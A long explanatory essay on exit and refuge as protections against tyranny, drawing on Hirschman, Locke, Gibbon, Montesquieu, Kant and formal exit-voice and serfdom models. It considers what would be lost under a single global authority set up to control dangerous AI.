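# Exit and Refuge as Protection against Despotic Rule, and Their Loss under a Global Sovereign

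## What are exit and refuge, and why do they matter for a single authority over AI?

Exit, in political theory, means leaving a ruler's control. Most people who do it emigrate, but someone who stays at home can also send money to a foreign bank or publish a banned book abroad. Refuge is a place or condition in which a ruler cannot reach a person. It may be another country, or a forest or a false name inside the ruler's own territory. For most of history, at least some people have had somewhere else to go. Exit and refuge matter for artificial intelligence (AI) because one possible answer to dangerous AI is a single worldwide authority with the power to control it, and such an authority might leave nowhere outside its reach.

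### Exit, voice and loyalty

The vocabulary comes from the economist Albert O. Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. Hirschman observed that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave, which is exit, or stay and complain in the hope of improving matters, which is voice. When a bank raises its fees, for example, a customer can exit by moving the account to a rival, or use voice by writing an angry letter to the manager. Loyalty is the attachment that makes people slow to leave even when they would be better off leaving. It gives voice time to work, since a loyal customer may go on complaining for a year before giving up on the bank.

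Hirschman wrote little about states in the book, and returned to them in an article, *Exit, Voice, and the State* (1978). One of its cases is Ireland, where about 15 of every 1,000 residents left each year in the late 1950s, the highest rate in a century. Most of them went from the countryside to British cities. This exit caused alarm at home, which led to voice. People called for new economic policies, the parties drew up plans, emigration became an issue in a parliamentary election for the first time, and in 1958 a national development plan went through unopposed. Emigration fell in the 1960s, though Hirschman left open whether the plan had worked or Britain's troubled economy had less room for newcomers. The article also describes loyalty as something a country can cultivate. For example, a record of staying out of wars or respecting human rights may keep people at home who could earn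 more elsewhere.

Unlike a bank, a state can stop people from leaving by closing its border, as East Germany did with the Berlin Wall in 1961. A person who leaves one state also has to get into another. The second state may offer asylum, which is protection for a person fleeing a different state, or it may admit the newcomer for its own benefit. Jurisdictional competition, the rivalry between governments over people, skills or capital that can move between them, can help an engineer or a merchant get in. It helps the poor less because, as Hirschman noted, the ability to "vote with one's feet" depends on income and wealth and is distributed very unequally in modern societies.

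### Four ways an outside jurisdiction protects people

The most obvious protection is rescue for those who leave. Hirschman himself left Berlin for Paris in April 1933, a few months after Hitler became chancellor. When France surrendered in 1940, he worked with Varian Fry of the Emergency Rescue Committee, helping artists and intellectuals over the Pyrenees into Spain and on towards the United States. Hannah Arendt and Marc Chagall got out this way. Rescue does nothing in itself for the people left behind, and it may even make their position worse by acting as a safety valve, since the ruler is more secure once discontented people have gone. Hirschman thought it obvious that the emigration of dissenters strengthens an authoritarian regime in the short run, and he pointed out that many such regimes deport their opponents for that reason.

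Restraint protects those who stay, because the ruler is afraid of losing them. Hirschman borrowed an illustration from the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss, who described the Nambikuara of central Brazil in 1944. If a Nambikuara chief demanded too much, kept too many women for himself or handled a food shortage badly, families would leave and join a band they believed was better managed. A chief who wants to keep his followers therefore has reason to restrain himself, which also benefits families that never leave. It is less certain how far chiefs really behaved this way, because the anthropologists recorded little about what bands did after losing members. Hirschman inferred that these bands must often have improved, since otherwise the successful ones would eventually have absorbed the rest. But he admitted another explanation for why this didn't happen, which is that bands above a certain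 size may work badly.

An outside jurisdiction can also serve as a base for opposition. The philosopher John Locke fled England for Holland in 1683, amid growing political unrest. He took an active part in an international community of exiled revolutionaries there, according to the biographical sketch *John Locke* (2010). He went home several years later and published his *Two Treatises of Government* anonymously in 1689. In the preface, he defended the new king William III's claim to the throne. William had crossed from Holland with an army the year before.

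The last protection is comparison. People who see or even hear about a society organized differently learn that their own arrangements are not the only ones possible. In *Second Treatise of Government*, Locke used comparison to answer opponents who held that hereditary monarchy was natural and God-given. He cited the peoples of America who lived beyond the reach of the empires of Peru and Mexico. They usually accepted a dead king's heir, he wrote, but passed him over if he seemed weak or incapable. Locke's account was secondhand and may be poor ethnography, but that hardly mattered to the argument, because English readers needed only to believe that such peoples existed.

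These protections can fail separately. Fugitives can escape only if they can cross the border and another government will let them in. Exiles can organize opposition abroad only if their host tolerates the trouble they cause. People can still compare their government with others when the border is closed, as long as news gets through. The possibility of exit restrains a ruler who believes people would leave, so it may work even when hardly anyone is leaving.

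### The argument for one authority, and Locke's objection

The argument for giving up any place beyond a ruler's reach is about safety, and it follows Thomas Hobbes. In *Leviathan*, Hobbes started from the observation that people are roughly equal in their power to kill, since the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or by joining with others. So nobody is safe by strength alone. Promises do not help much, because "covenants, without the sword, are but words", as he wrote in the chapter *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Commonwealth*. An alliance for a single war does not help for long either, because the allies fall out once their common enemy has gone. Hobbes's remedy was for everyone to hand their power to a sovereign, one person or one assembly strong enough to frighten them all into keeping the peace.

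Hobbes was writing about the people of one country, whose sovereign's job included defending them against foreigners. The modern extension of his argument puts everyone under one sovereign. If a technology such as an AI system or an engineered virus could kill everyone, control by most governments would not be enough, because a single laboratory outside the rules could do the damage. A treaty would not prevent this unless someone could enforce it. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, accepts a cautious version of this argument in an article on totalitarian regimes that might never end. It concludes that international institutions with strong enforcement powers might be needed against catastrophic risks, but that totalitarian actors could also capture them. It is unsure how to weigh that possible need against the risk of capture.

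Locke granted that government is the proper remedy for a condition in which everybody is judge in their own case. But "absolute monarchs are but men", he objected, and a monarch whom no one may question is still a judge in his own case, with a multitude to carry out the sentence. He argued that a person exposed to the arbitrary power of one man who commands 100,000 is much worse off than a person exposed to the arbitrary power of 100,000 single men. The single men do not act together, and a person can resist any of them on more or less equal terms. The commander's will is no more likely to be good than theirs, but he has 100,000 times the force of any one of them.

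Dangerous technology changes this arithmetic. Each of Locke's single men can do only local harm. Suppose instead that each had the means to kill everyone, and a one-in-a-million chance each year of using it, through malice or by accident. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one of the 100,000 does so within a year is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000, or about 9.5 per cent. Over a century, someone would almost certainly do so. The figures are invented, but they show that the disagreement depends largely on questions that the works of Hobbes and Locke can't settle: how many people or groups could get such a technology, how likely they are to misuse it, and how likely a ruler with the power to stop them all would be to turn on his subjects.

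Locke did not object to strong government as long as it ruled by settled, published laws and the lawmakers lived under the laws they made. A follower of Locke could therefore consistently accept a world body that only inspected data centres, if something could reliably hold it to that role.

### What counts as a global sovereign

A global sovereign is an authority with final control everywhere, so no independent jurisdiction lies outside it. It could be one person, an assembly, or a state that has subdued the rest. On Locke's account, treaties alone would not create such an authority, because rulers remain independent of one another however many leagues they make, unless they agree to form a single community, "one body politic". Locke used the term "federative power" for a community's power to make war, peace and alliances with those outside it. A global sovereign would have no use for this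 power, because no independent community would remain outside it.

Several weaker arrangements can resemble a global sovereign, and the easiest way to tell them apart is to ask what happens to a fugitive. A dominant state is stronger than any other, but a smaller country may still refuse to hand over someone the dominant state wants. A treaty body with narrow powers, such as over AI development, has no power over whom its members shelter. A federation of independent members may run some things in common, but each member keeps its own borders and courts and can withdraw. The United States is not a federation in this sense, because a man in Ohio who is wanted by the federal government would still be under its jurisdiction if he moved to Indiana.

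One of these arrangements could turn into a global sovereign without any formal change. 80,000 Hours points out that a state with a large enough lead in AI might not need to conquer anyone, since threats alone could make its rivals adopt its policies or surrender control of critical systems. If threats also persuaded every other government to send back every fugitive, there would be no refuge left, even though national borders had stayed the same.

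Locke never had to deal with a ruler like that. He thought it plain that the world "never was, nor ever will be" without independent rulers, and he mentioned a single lawful government for the whole earth only as an absurd consequence of his opponents' reasoning. The absolute monarchs he attacked had neighbours. A bad king of England could do the English great harm, but some of them could escape across the sea, and a foreign prince might arrive with an army. Without neighbours, tyranny compares even worse with disorder than it did for Locke, because the tyrant's subjects lose both their means of escape and the outside help that might remove him. 80,000 Hours gives particular weight to the loss of outside help, since pressure from other states is one of the main ways in which totalitarian regimes have fallen. The same probability of a bad ruler is therefore a stronger reason against the proposal,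 because the mistake would be much harder to undo.

Losing exit could also have benefits, since Hirschman expected people to use voice more when they could not use exit. He argued that owners of capital in the largest capitalist countries feel they have nowhere else to go, so they try to influence public opinion and government policy, and they concede reforms where the need is obvious. This is somewhat reassuring, but only where people can speak up without going to prison. Refuge can also protect people who do not deserve it. Hirschman observed that the rich often move their capital abroad to defeat taxes and reforms that would help the poor. A country beyond the reach of an AI authority could take in a dissident, but it could equally become an AI haven, a jurisdiction where development that is forbidden or restricted elsewhere can continue. If the argument from Hobbes is right, the authority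 would exist to prevent such havens.

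## Why did earlier thinkers believe that many states protect people from tyrants?

Locke assumed that every ruler would have neighbours. Over the next century, several writers asked how those neighbours helped a ruler's own subjects, and some came to see Europe's division into many states as one of its people's main protections against tyranny.

### Rome, where there was nowhere to run

The historian Edward Gibbon drew the contrast with Rome in *Decline and Fall* (1776), in the chapter *Of the Constitution of the Roman Empire in the Age of the Antonines*. He thought the Romans under emperors like Caligula and Nero were more wretched than the victims of tyranny in any other age or country, partly because they remembered being free and partly because they could not escape. Beyond the frontier, an enemy of the emperor would find only ocean, desert, hostile tribes whose language he did not know,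 and dependent kings who would gladly hand him back to please Rome. Even banishment kept a man inside the empire, on the rocky island of Seriphus or beside the frozen Danube. Gibbon wrote that the world had become "a safe and dreary prison", where "safe" meant secure against escape.

Gibbon thought a universal ruler could be good. In the same chapter he called the years from the death of Domitian to the accession of Commodus (AD 96 to 180), when absolute emperors happened to be wise, the happiest in human history. But this happiness depended on one man's character, and nobody had any protection when a bad emperor took power.

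In Gibbon's Europe, a man who angered a king could slip over a nearby border and find a secure refuge, a new fortune to match his abilities, the freedom to complain and perhaps the means of revenge. Gibbon thought that neighbours also restrained a tyrant directly, through the example of his equals, the dread of censure, the advice of allies and the fear of enemies. Whereas a Nambikuara chief worries about losing families, Gibbon's king worries mainly about other kings, so this restraint doesn't require anyone to emigrate and could protect even a peasant who would never travel ten miles from home.

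Rome had one strong, independent neighbour, the Parthian empire to the east. According to Montesquieu's *The Spirit of Laws* (1748), it was little use as a refuge because deserts had formed between the two empires, armies stood along the frontier, and there was "not so much as communication between them". Gibbon noted that the independent states of modern Europe, by contrast, resembled one another in religion, language and manners. A fugitive needs a place he can reach and make a living in, which the existence of another independent state does not guarantee.

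Gibbon, in *General Observations on the Fall of the Roman Empire*, added an argument about the number of rulers. The happiness of a hundred million Romans depended on the merit of one or two men, "perhaps children". Europe in his day had twelve powerful kingdoms, three respectable commonwealths and a variety of smaller states, so an able ruler might reign in the north while fools slept on the thrones of the south. Suppose each monarch has a one-in-five chance of being a tyrant. A single emperor then puts everybody under tyranny one time in five, while twelve kings, if their characters are independent, will all be tyrants at once about one time in 240 million.

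If the twelve kingdoms are equal in size, the average share of people living under a tyrant is one-fifth in both cases, so having many rulers doesn't by itself reduce the amount of tyranny. It does make it almost certain that a decent government exists somewhere, but that helps a tyrant's subjects only if they can get there or if the comparison restrains the tyrant. Gibbon wrote that "fear and shame" restrained the abuses of tyranny in Europe, but he named no king who had held back for either reason.

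### Wealth that a king could not seize

Most wealth was once hard to move because it consisted of land and buildings. Hirschman relates that the political theorist James Harrington based his 1656 account of politics on landed property alone, and defended the choice by comparing money to a falcon that is always ready to fly off. Montesquieu saw the mobility of money as a protection against tyrants.

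Montesquieu wrote that medieval kings imprisoned and tortured their Jewish subjects to get money from them. King John of England's men, he wrote, pulled out one man's teeth, one a day for seven days, until the man paid ten thousand marks of silver to keep the eighth. According to Montesquieu, the bill of exchange changed this.

With such a bill, a merchant in Bordeaux who wanted money in Amsterdam could pay French coin to a local banker. The banker gave him a letter instructing a correspondent in Amsterdam to pay a stated sum in Dutch money, on a stated date, to the merchant or someone he named. The merchant mailed the letter or carried it himself. The correspondent paid and later settled with the Bordeaux banker, often by offsetting the sum against payments going the other way, so little or no coin had to cross the border. Officials who searched the merchant's house or ship would find no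 silver. The bills were vulnerable because they relied on trust. The historian Francesca Trivellato explains in *Between Usury and the "Spirit of Commerce"* (2016) that they extended credit without collateral, and that whether other people would accept one depended on the reputation of those who had endorsed it.

Montesquieu thought that Jews expelled from medieval France had invented the bill of exchange by sending secret letters from Lombardy to the people keeping their goods. Trivellato shows that this was a legend, which the Bordeaux lawyer Estienne Cleirac was probably the first to print, in 1647, and that no single person or group invented these bills. The mistake barely weakens the political argument, because merchants of all kinds routinely used bills of exchange in Montesquieu's lifetime.

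A king who seized a merchant's goods would now gain those goods but frighten away much other wealth. Montesquieu wrote that princes therefore had to govern more prudently than they had intended, because great exertions of authority turned out to be "impolitic". They did not have to become better men to do so, and he thought it lucky that people whose passions prompt them to be wicked have an interest in being humane.

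He made a similar argument about coinage. Roman emperors short of money had mixed copper into their silver coins, and by the reign of Gallienus the coins were just copper with a silver coating. He thought a modern king who tried this would fool nobody, because bankers compared all the money in the world and the good coin would go abroad. This protection reached further down the social scale than the bill of exchange did, because a labourer who had never seen a bill was still paid in the king's coin.

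Montesquieu's own example of a ruler who refused the bargain was the empress of Russia. He reported that in 1745 she expelled the Jews because they were sending abroad the money of people banished to Siberia and of foreigners in her service. Her subjects could neither leave nor send their property out without permission. Montesquieu believed that Russia wanted to give up despotism but could not, because commerce depended on an exchange that its laws made impossible. Mobile wealth is therefore a much weaker restraint on a ruler who would accept poverty to keep control than on one who values trade more.

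In Book V of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith applied the same reasoning to taxes. Anyone can see how much land a man has, but finding out how much capital he has would take an inquisition that no people would tolerate. A landowner also cannot move his estate, while the owner of capital "is properly a citizen of the world" and will take it somewhere he can enjoy it in peace. Governments had therefore settled for low and very rough assessments. Smith guessed that the English land tax, which was also supposed to cover capital, rated most capital at barely a fiftieth of its real value. In Hamburg, each citizen put money in the public coffer and swore that it was a quarter of one per cent of all he owned, without saying what the total was.

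Smith thought that workers had a stake in this too, because capital employs labour, and wages and rents fall when it leaves. But the same chapter describes people who got little protection from capital's ability to leave. French farmers paid a tax called the personal *taille*, which in 1775 was set to raise about 40 million livres from the provinces where the king's officials assessed it directly. No farmer could be certain beforehand what he would owe, and the assessors were often moved by friendship, party animosity or private resentment. A farmer could not respond by withdrawing his capital, because he needed it to work the land he rented. French farmers remained subject to arbitrary taxation even though France had many neighbours and many merchants with bills of exchange.

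Mobile capital does even less for someone whose offence has nothing to do with property. A king can jail a poor preacher without giving any banker a reason to move. The people mobile capital does protect may feel little obligation to anyone else. The philosopher David Hume, whom Hirschman contrasts with Montesquieu on this point, complained that the holders of government debt had "no connexions with the state" and could enjoy their income in any part of the globe.

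### An asylum across the Atlantic

Anne-Robert-Jacques Turgot, the French finance minister until his dismissal in 1776, expected the movement of people to restrain rulers, as Montesquieu expected the movement of money to. In his *Lettre de M. Turgot, Ministre d'État en France*, written in March 1778 to the Welsh minister and pamphleteer Richard Price, he said that the asylum America offered to the oppressed of all nations was a consolation to the earth. He reasoned that European governments would have to be "just and enlightened" because people could now easily escape the consequences of a bad one. Hirschman comments that Turgot treats the state like a firm that has to improve because its customers are leaving.

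Turgot's letter to Price is the clearest eighteenth-century statement of the idea that rulers restrain themselves for fear of losing people. In principle, this protection extends to people without property, but many of them could not afford the voyage, although some paid for it by binding themselves to years of labour. America also offered no refuge to the people held there as slaves. Turgot worried that it might come to resemble Europe, with separate powers quarrelling over territory and trade. He was also making a forecast, and had no evidence yet that any government had improved. He asked Price not to answer in detail by post, because the reply would certainly be opened.

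### One ruler over everyone

In his essay on perpetual peace (1795), the German philosopher Immanuel Kant preferred separate states to a universal monarchy, in which one power has outgrown and absorbed the rest. He admitted that separate states live in a condition of war, or at least under the threat of it, unless a federation prevents the fighting. But he argued that laws lose their force as the territory under them grows, so a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" that destroys the seeds of good and then collapses into anarchy. He thought peace should come from a balance among vigorous competitors rather than from the weakening of them all.

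Scholars dispute how much Kant's argument rules out. Pauline Kleingeld, in *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004), reads him as warning against a world state set up by force. His wording supports this reading, since he writes of a power that has come to dominate the others. But his reason, that law weakens with distance, seems to apply equally to a union that everyone had joined willingly.

Kant's argument does not depend on people finding refuge abroad or on rulers being restrained by the possibility that their subjects will leave. It would hold even if nobody wanted to emigrate. It is also unexpectedly reassuring, because it implies that a universal despotism would be too large to last. However, size would not be an obstacle for a ruler who could govern at any distance.

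The political philosopher Leo Strauss imagined a ruler much like that while arguing with Alexandre Kojève, a Russian-born philosopher in Paris. Kojève believed that history was heading towards a "universal and homogeneous state" that would include all humanity, abolish classes and satisfy everybody by recognising them as equals. *Legitimacy and Legality, Thinking and Ruling in the Closed Society* (Howse, 2014) describes their dispute, including whether such a state was possible, desirable or even inevitable. Strauss replied in *Restatement*, an essay first published in the 1950s and reprinted in 2008. He argued that philosophers under earlier tyrants could survive by going underground, writing so that only careful readers caught their meaning, or by moving to another country when life became unbearable. A universal tyrant would leave them no other country, and with modern technology and terror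 he could hunt down even the most modest attempts at independent thought.

Kojève could answer that nobody needs to escape from a state that satisfies everyone, but Strauss doubted that any state would. His argument is only about rescuing a small group of people, who need not be rich. It also depends less than Kant's on the universal ruler being incompetent.

### Staying as a sign of consent

In an older argument than the one about protection, the freedom to leave helps to justify the government, because anyone who is free to leave but stays has in some sense agreed to do so.

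In Plato's dialogue *Crito*, an Athenian court has condemned Socrates to death, and his friend Crito offers to smuggle him out of prison and abroad. Socrates imagines the laws of Athens objecting. They say that any citizen who has grown up and seen how the city is run may take his property and go wherever he likes, and that one who stays has agreed by his conduct to obey the laws or persuade them to change. Socrates had seventy years in which to leave, but he hardly ever went abroad except on military service, and he could have proposed exile at his trial. He refuses Crito's offer and stays to be executed.

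Locke made the idea more general and a good deal thinner. In the *Second Treatise* he held that anyone who enjoys any part of a government's territory consents tacitly to obey it while he does so, whether he owns land there, takes a lodging for a week or merely travels freely on the highway. A man who has consented only in this way may give up his land and go, either to join another commonwealth or to found a new one in some empty place. (One who has consented expressly, by an actual promise, is bound for good.)

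Hume thought it was absurd to say that most people consent to their government by staying in the country. In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), he questioned whether a poor peasant or artisan is free to leave when he knows no foreign language or customs and lives from day to day on small wages. He compared this to claiming that a man consents to a ship's captain by remaining on board, though he was carried there asleep and would drown if he jumped off. Hume also raised the case of rulers who forbid departure, citing a Roman knight whom the government of Tiberius treated as a criminal for trying to flee to the Parthians. He thought the closest thing to real tacit consent was a foreigner settling in a country whose ruler and laws he already knew.

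If nobody could leave, staying would not be evidence of consent. Socrates could not have agreed to obey the laws of Athens by choosing to stay, and Locke's dissatisfied landowner would have no other commonwealth to join and no empty place to found one. A world government could still ask for express consent, for instance by holding a vote, but anyone who voted no would live under it anyway.

Hume based the duty to obey on society's need for government rather than on any promise, so on his view a universal ruler who kept the peace and did justice could have a claim to obedience even though his subjects had no other state to move to. The rich would lose the choice to leave, which the peasant, if Hume was right about him, never had.

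## How does the chance to leave change what a ruler does?

Turgot expected European rulers to become just and enlightened once their subjects could escape to America, but he did not say how just. That depends on how good life is abroad, how hard it is to get there, and how much the ruler would lose if people left. Simple algebra shows how these three factors combine.

### How much a ruler can take

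Suppose a woman produces goods worth *y* in a year and her ruler takes *t* of them. Life abroad would be worth *w* to her, and her losses from leaving would total *c*, counting the fare, the house she cannot sell, the risk of prison and the pain of parting from her family. Her outside option, or the net value she could expect from leaving, is *w* − *c*. She stays as long as *y* − *t* is at least *w* − *c*, so the ruler can take at most *y* − *w* + *c* without losing her.

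If *y* is 100, *w* is 70 and *c* is 20, the ruler can take 50. That leaves her with 50, the same as she would have if she left. Even a ruler who cares nothing for her will stop there, without her having to leave. If life abroad gets worse and *w* falls to 60, he can take 60, and she becomes poorer because of a change in another country.

Now suppose the ruler guards the border, as East Germany did, and raises *c* to 90. The formula gives 120, which is more than she produces, so exit no longer limits what he can take. He still has to leave her enough to live on, and he may have to worry about revolt. If she needs 30 to survive and revolt is hopeless, he can take 70. He could have taken that much once *c* reached 40, so a border can remove the protection of exit without being impassable.

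Closing the border gains this ruler 20 a year from each subject like her, which is her outside option of 50 minus the 30 she needs to live. He will close it if the guards cost less than he gains. A better outside option therefore protects people more while it lasts, but it also gives the ruler more reason to take it away.

People also differ in how easily they can leave. Suppose leaving would cost an engineer 20 and a farmer 40, and the ruler can take at most 50 from the engineer and 70 from the farmer before they leave. If he has to take the same amount from both, he gets 100 by taking 50 from each, but only 70 by taking 70 from the farmer after the engineer has gone. The engineer's chance to leave then protects the farmer too. But if there are nine farmers for every engineer, the ruler gets 630 by taking 70 from each farmer and letting the engineer go, against 500 by taking 50 from all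 ten people. And if he can charge each person a different amount, the engineer's mobility doesn't protect the farmer in either case. This may be part of why Montesquieu's argument worked better for coinage, which was the same for everyone, than for the French *taille*, which officials assessed farmer by farmer.

### When the ruler is glad to see people go

So far the ruler has wanted to keep everybody, but the chance to leave restrains him only if he is worse off when a person goes. Suppose a dissident pays 50 in tax but costs 60 to watch. The ruler gains 10 if she leaves, so her threat to go doesn't restrain him, and he might even pay for her journey. When people leave, a ruler can lose taxes, work, military service or political support, but he would lose less if he could replace workers and soldiers with AI.

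Hirschman gives a simple example from the Kayapó of central Brazil. When their leaders could not settle a quarrel, the people involved fought a formal duel, which sometimes drew in the whole village, and the losers had to move out. He suspected that those who remained were mostly satisfied to see them go, a "good riddance" reaction. Nobody had a reason to govern the village better in order to keep the losers. By contrast, when Nambikuara families left for a better-managed band, their chief lost followers he wanted.

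A ruler can need one group and be happy to lose another. He may treat surgeons well because they could work abroad, but jail poets who could leave just as easily.

### Leaving as the threat behind a complaint

Being able to leave can also affect whether a ruler listens to complaints. Clark, Golder and Golder (2017) model this in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* as a game between a citizen and a government that has taken something worth 1 from her. She can leave, accept the loss silently, or complain, which takes some effort and may be dangerous. If she complains, the government either returns what it took or ignores her. If it ignores her, she decides whether to leave or stay.

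We can solve the game by starting with its last move, when a citizen whose complaint has failed decides whether to leave. Leaving is worth *E* to her and staying without the benefit is worth 0, so she will leave only if *E* is above 0. If it isn't, the government knows she will stay, so it ignores her and keeps both her and what it took. If *E* is above 0, the government can keep only one of them. Keeping her is worth *L* to the government and keeping what it took is worth 1, so it gives in only if *L* is greater than 1.

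So a complaint works only if the citizen would really leave and the government needs her more than it needs what it took. Suppose complaining lowers her payoff by 0.2, leaving is worth 0.3 and *L* is 1.5. She complains, gets her benefit back and ends up with 0.8. If *L* is only 0.8, the government would ignore her, so she leaves without complaining first. If leaving is worth −0.1, she stays and says nothing.

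In a longer version of the game, the government first decides whether to take anything. It takes from everyone except the citizens it depends on who could credibly leave. Clark and colleagues offer this as an answer to Locke's worry about Hobbes's sovereign, arguing that the sovereign will limit himself if he depends on people who have a credible way out. This makes power hard to see, because the best-treated people neither leave nor complain when the government is already doing what they want. But people with no way out may be just as quiet, even under a government that depends on them.

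Clark and colleagues use "exit" for any withdrawal of loyalty, so their argument does not depend on emigration. A person who votes against the government, or works less because taxes have gone up, has exited in their sense while remaining under the ruler's control. Their result is therefore closer to the claim that a complaint is effective only if the complainer can withhold something the ruler values. A farmer behind a closed border can still work slowly, but this is a weaker threat than leaving because the ruler can have him beaten.

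### Why a ruler might leave the door open

An individual complaint is often useless, and organising a large one takes work. *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* (Gehlbach, 2006) takes that work into account. In the model, a population and its leaders divide a pie worth 1. If the people leave, they get their outside option and the leaders get what they can produce alone. These two amounts add up to less than 1, so both sides always prefer some division of the pie to the people leaving.

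When people have not organised, the leaders make them a take-it-or-leave-it offer that is just enough to keep them from leaving. If they organise, they can bargain, and in the simplest version the two sides split the gain from staying together equally. Suppose the two sides have 1 in total if they stay together, while the people would get 0.3 by leaving and the leaders would have 0.1 without them. The gain from staying together is then 0.6. The people get 0.3 if they are unorganised, and 0.3 plus half the gain, or 0.6, if they organise. They will organise if it costs them less than the extra 0.3.

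If leaving becomes easier and the outside option rises to 0.5, unorganised people get 0.5 and organised people get 0.7, so organising gains them only 0.2. If the effort of organising takes away 0.25, people who organised before will no longer do so. Easy exit weakens voice here, as Hirschman feared. But the people are better off, because they now get 0.5 without a struggle, whereas before they got 0.6 minus the 0.25 lost to organising, or 0.35.

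The leaders also do better when leaving is easy, keeping 0.5 rather than the 0.4 they keep when leaving is harder and the people have organised. A ruler who makes leaving a little harder may therefore end up with less, unless he also makes organising harder. If he arrests enough organisers to raise the cost of organising above 0.3, the people go back to accepting 0.3 in silence and he keeps 0.7. Gehlbach concludes that leaders always gain when organising gets harder, whereas making it harder to leave can help or hurt them. This fits dictators who let critics emigrate while cracking down on dissent at home.

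How much the ruler needs people also affects whether they organise. If the leaders could get 0.5 without them instead of 0.1, people with an outside option of 0.3 would get only 0.4 by organising. That gain of 0.1 over their outside option would no longer justify the 0.25 they give up to organise. Gehlbach suggests that something similar happened in Russia in the 1990s, when workers often put up with long delays in their wages. The delays were concentrated among firms that dominated their local labour market and had little to fear from workers leaving.

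The model also complicates Hirschman's view of loyalty. A patriot who would find it painful to live abroad has a worse alternative to staying, so the leaders can offer her less. Loyalty helps people only if it makes them more willing to organise, for instance because they feel a duty to fight for their rights.

Everyone in the model is identical and knows what everyone else wants, so leaders always offer just enough to keep people, and nobody leaves. Real rulers misjudge people and sometimes drive out those who cause trouble. More seriously, the model simplifies by assuming that people organise whenever doing so would benefit them as a group.

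### What people do when there is no way out

In practice, people would rather share the benefits of a protest while their neighbours take the risk. Leonard Schoppa, in *Taking Voice Seriously*, objects that both models ignore this problem, which he considers central to politics. He argues that people are more likely to solve it when leaving is hard.

One of his reasons involves sudden shocks. If a dictator multiplies the price of water by five, everyone who cannot move somewhere cheaper is in trouble at the same moment, because nobody can do without water. Each person can then expect many others to protest, which makes it safer to join in. The other reason is that protest spreads through friends and neighbours, and people who expect to move away soon have less time to build these ties.

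A government may respond long before a revolt could succeed, because it doesn't know how much people will tolerate. A dictator might first double the price of water, watch for meetings and pamphlets, and pull back when they appear. Schoppa cites evidence that brief peasant rebellions led rulers to cut taxes even though peasants could rarely overthrow them. He expects governments to respond best when leaving is very easy or almost impossible, and worst in between, when some people leave and the rest are too few or too scattered to organise. He arrived at this pattern by reasoning, and it still needs testing.

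Schoppa and Clark and colleagues disagree less than they seem to. Schoppa accepts that if a ruler knows exactly what people will do and gains only what they lose, an organised group must be able to withdraw its loyalty, for example by rebelling. His argument is strongest where rulers are unsure what their subjects will do, want the economy to grow or have to win elections. Clark and colleagues are more convincing about a ruler who watches people closely, can break up a group before it grows, and doesn't mind if the country stays poor. In North Korea, people can hardly leave or protest. A closed border may give people more reason to organise, but it doesn't give them the means, and a government that can stop people leaving can often stop them meeting.

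### Open land and the making of serfs

Like rulers, landlords have long had an incentive to close off a good way out. When empty land is plentiful, a peasant who dislikes a landlord can leave and start a farm. This option can protect the peasant, but it can also lead the landlord to take away the peasant's freedom.

Domar (1969), in *The Causes of Slavery*, explained the problem from the landlord's side. If anybody can have a farm, a hired worker has to earn about as much as he would on his own land, which leaves almost nothing for an employer. In the first model, suppose a peasant produces 100 on an estate, could make 95 on his own farm and would pay 5 to move. The landlord can take 10. If the law ties the peasant to the estate and he needs 30 to live, the landlord can take 70. Forbidding him to leave is worth 60 a year to the landlord, three times as much as in the earlier example, because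 the peasant could make so much on his own farm.

Russia was Domar's main case. Between 1492 and 1595, the Moscow state spent 50 years at war with Poland-Lithuania and Sweden, and it could not pay enough soldiers out of taxes. So it gave soldiers land and expected them to live off the peasants who worked it. But from 1552 the conquest of the Volga opened up better soil to the east, and many peasants left the centre. Landowners competed for those who remained, and the magnates outbid the soldiers. The government gradually restricted the right to move, and by the middle of the seventeenth century the peasants were serfs. Two hundred years later, Russian novelists still measured a landowner's standing by how many "souls" he owned and seldom mentioned how much land he had.

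Domar summed this up by saying that free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work cannot all exist together, though any two can. The northern United States had free land and free farmers, and therefore few great landlords. Where land was free, a government that wanted a landlord class had to take away the peasants' freedom. When population grows and the land fills up, landlords no longer need force. If the same peasant could make only 35 elsewhere, the landlord could take 70 from him and still leave him free to go.

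Domar gave most of the credit for the idea to the Dutch scholar Herman Nieboer, whose 1900 book tested it against extensive anthropological and historical evidence. But Domar thought Nieboer had treated open land as too decisive and ignored the role of governments. Hirschman similarly argued that open land helped some forest peoples live without a state but could favour slavery in a society that already had lords.

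The Black Death seemed a good test of Domar's hypothesis because it suddenly left Europe with far more land per worker. Afterwards, serfdom faded in the west and grew harsher in the east. Domar admitted that his hypothesis was of little value in explaining why serfdom had not returned to England. Acemoglu and Wolitzky, in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, show how a labor shortage can either increase or reduce coercion. It raises the price of what workers produce, which gives employers more reason to use force, but it also gives workers better places to go, which makes force less effective. Towns that took in runaways could therefore have made the second effect outweigh the first in the west.

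In *Was Domar Right?*, Klein, Ogilvie and Edwards (2021) avoided the differences between countries by comparing villages within Bohemia, now part of the Czech Republic, in 1757. A serf there needed the lord's consent even to move to another village on the same estate, and the state obliged lords to return one another's runaways. An earlier version of the paper, by Klein and Ogilvie, covered 11,349 villages. Lords extracted more forced labour where there was more land per worker. The effect was modest for human labour alone and much larger when the work of draught animals was included. Households with bigger farms owed more labour by law, so part of the pattern may reflect how much they could bear rather than how badly a lord wanted to keep them.

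Estonia offers a cleaner test, because plague struck neighbouring manors very unequally and for no obvious reason. Raster (2023), in *Contagious coercion*, collected thousands of contracts recording how many days serfs had to work for their lord. The plague of 1710–12 killed an estimated 57 per cent of the population, and manors that lost more people later demanded more labour from the survivors. The average demand was about 27 days a week for each *haken*, a unit of roughly six hectares, shared among households and their farmhands. A manor whose loss was one standard deviation larger demanded about two more days, or about five more in an estimate based only on recorded plague deaths. The increase was greater where serfs had fewer outside options. After Estonia abolished serfdom in 1816–19, landlords could still demand labour as rent, but peasants could legally move. Those who did went to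 manors that asked for 2.28 fewer days per *haken* a week on average.

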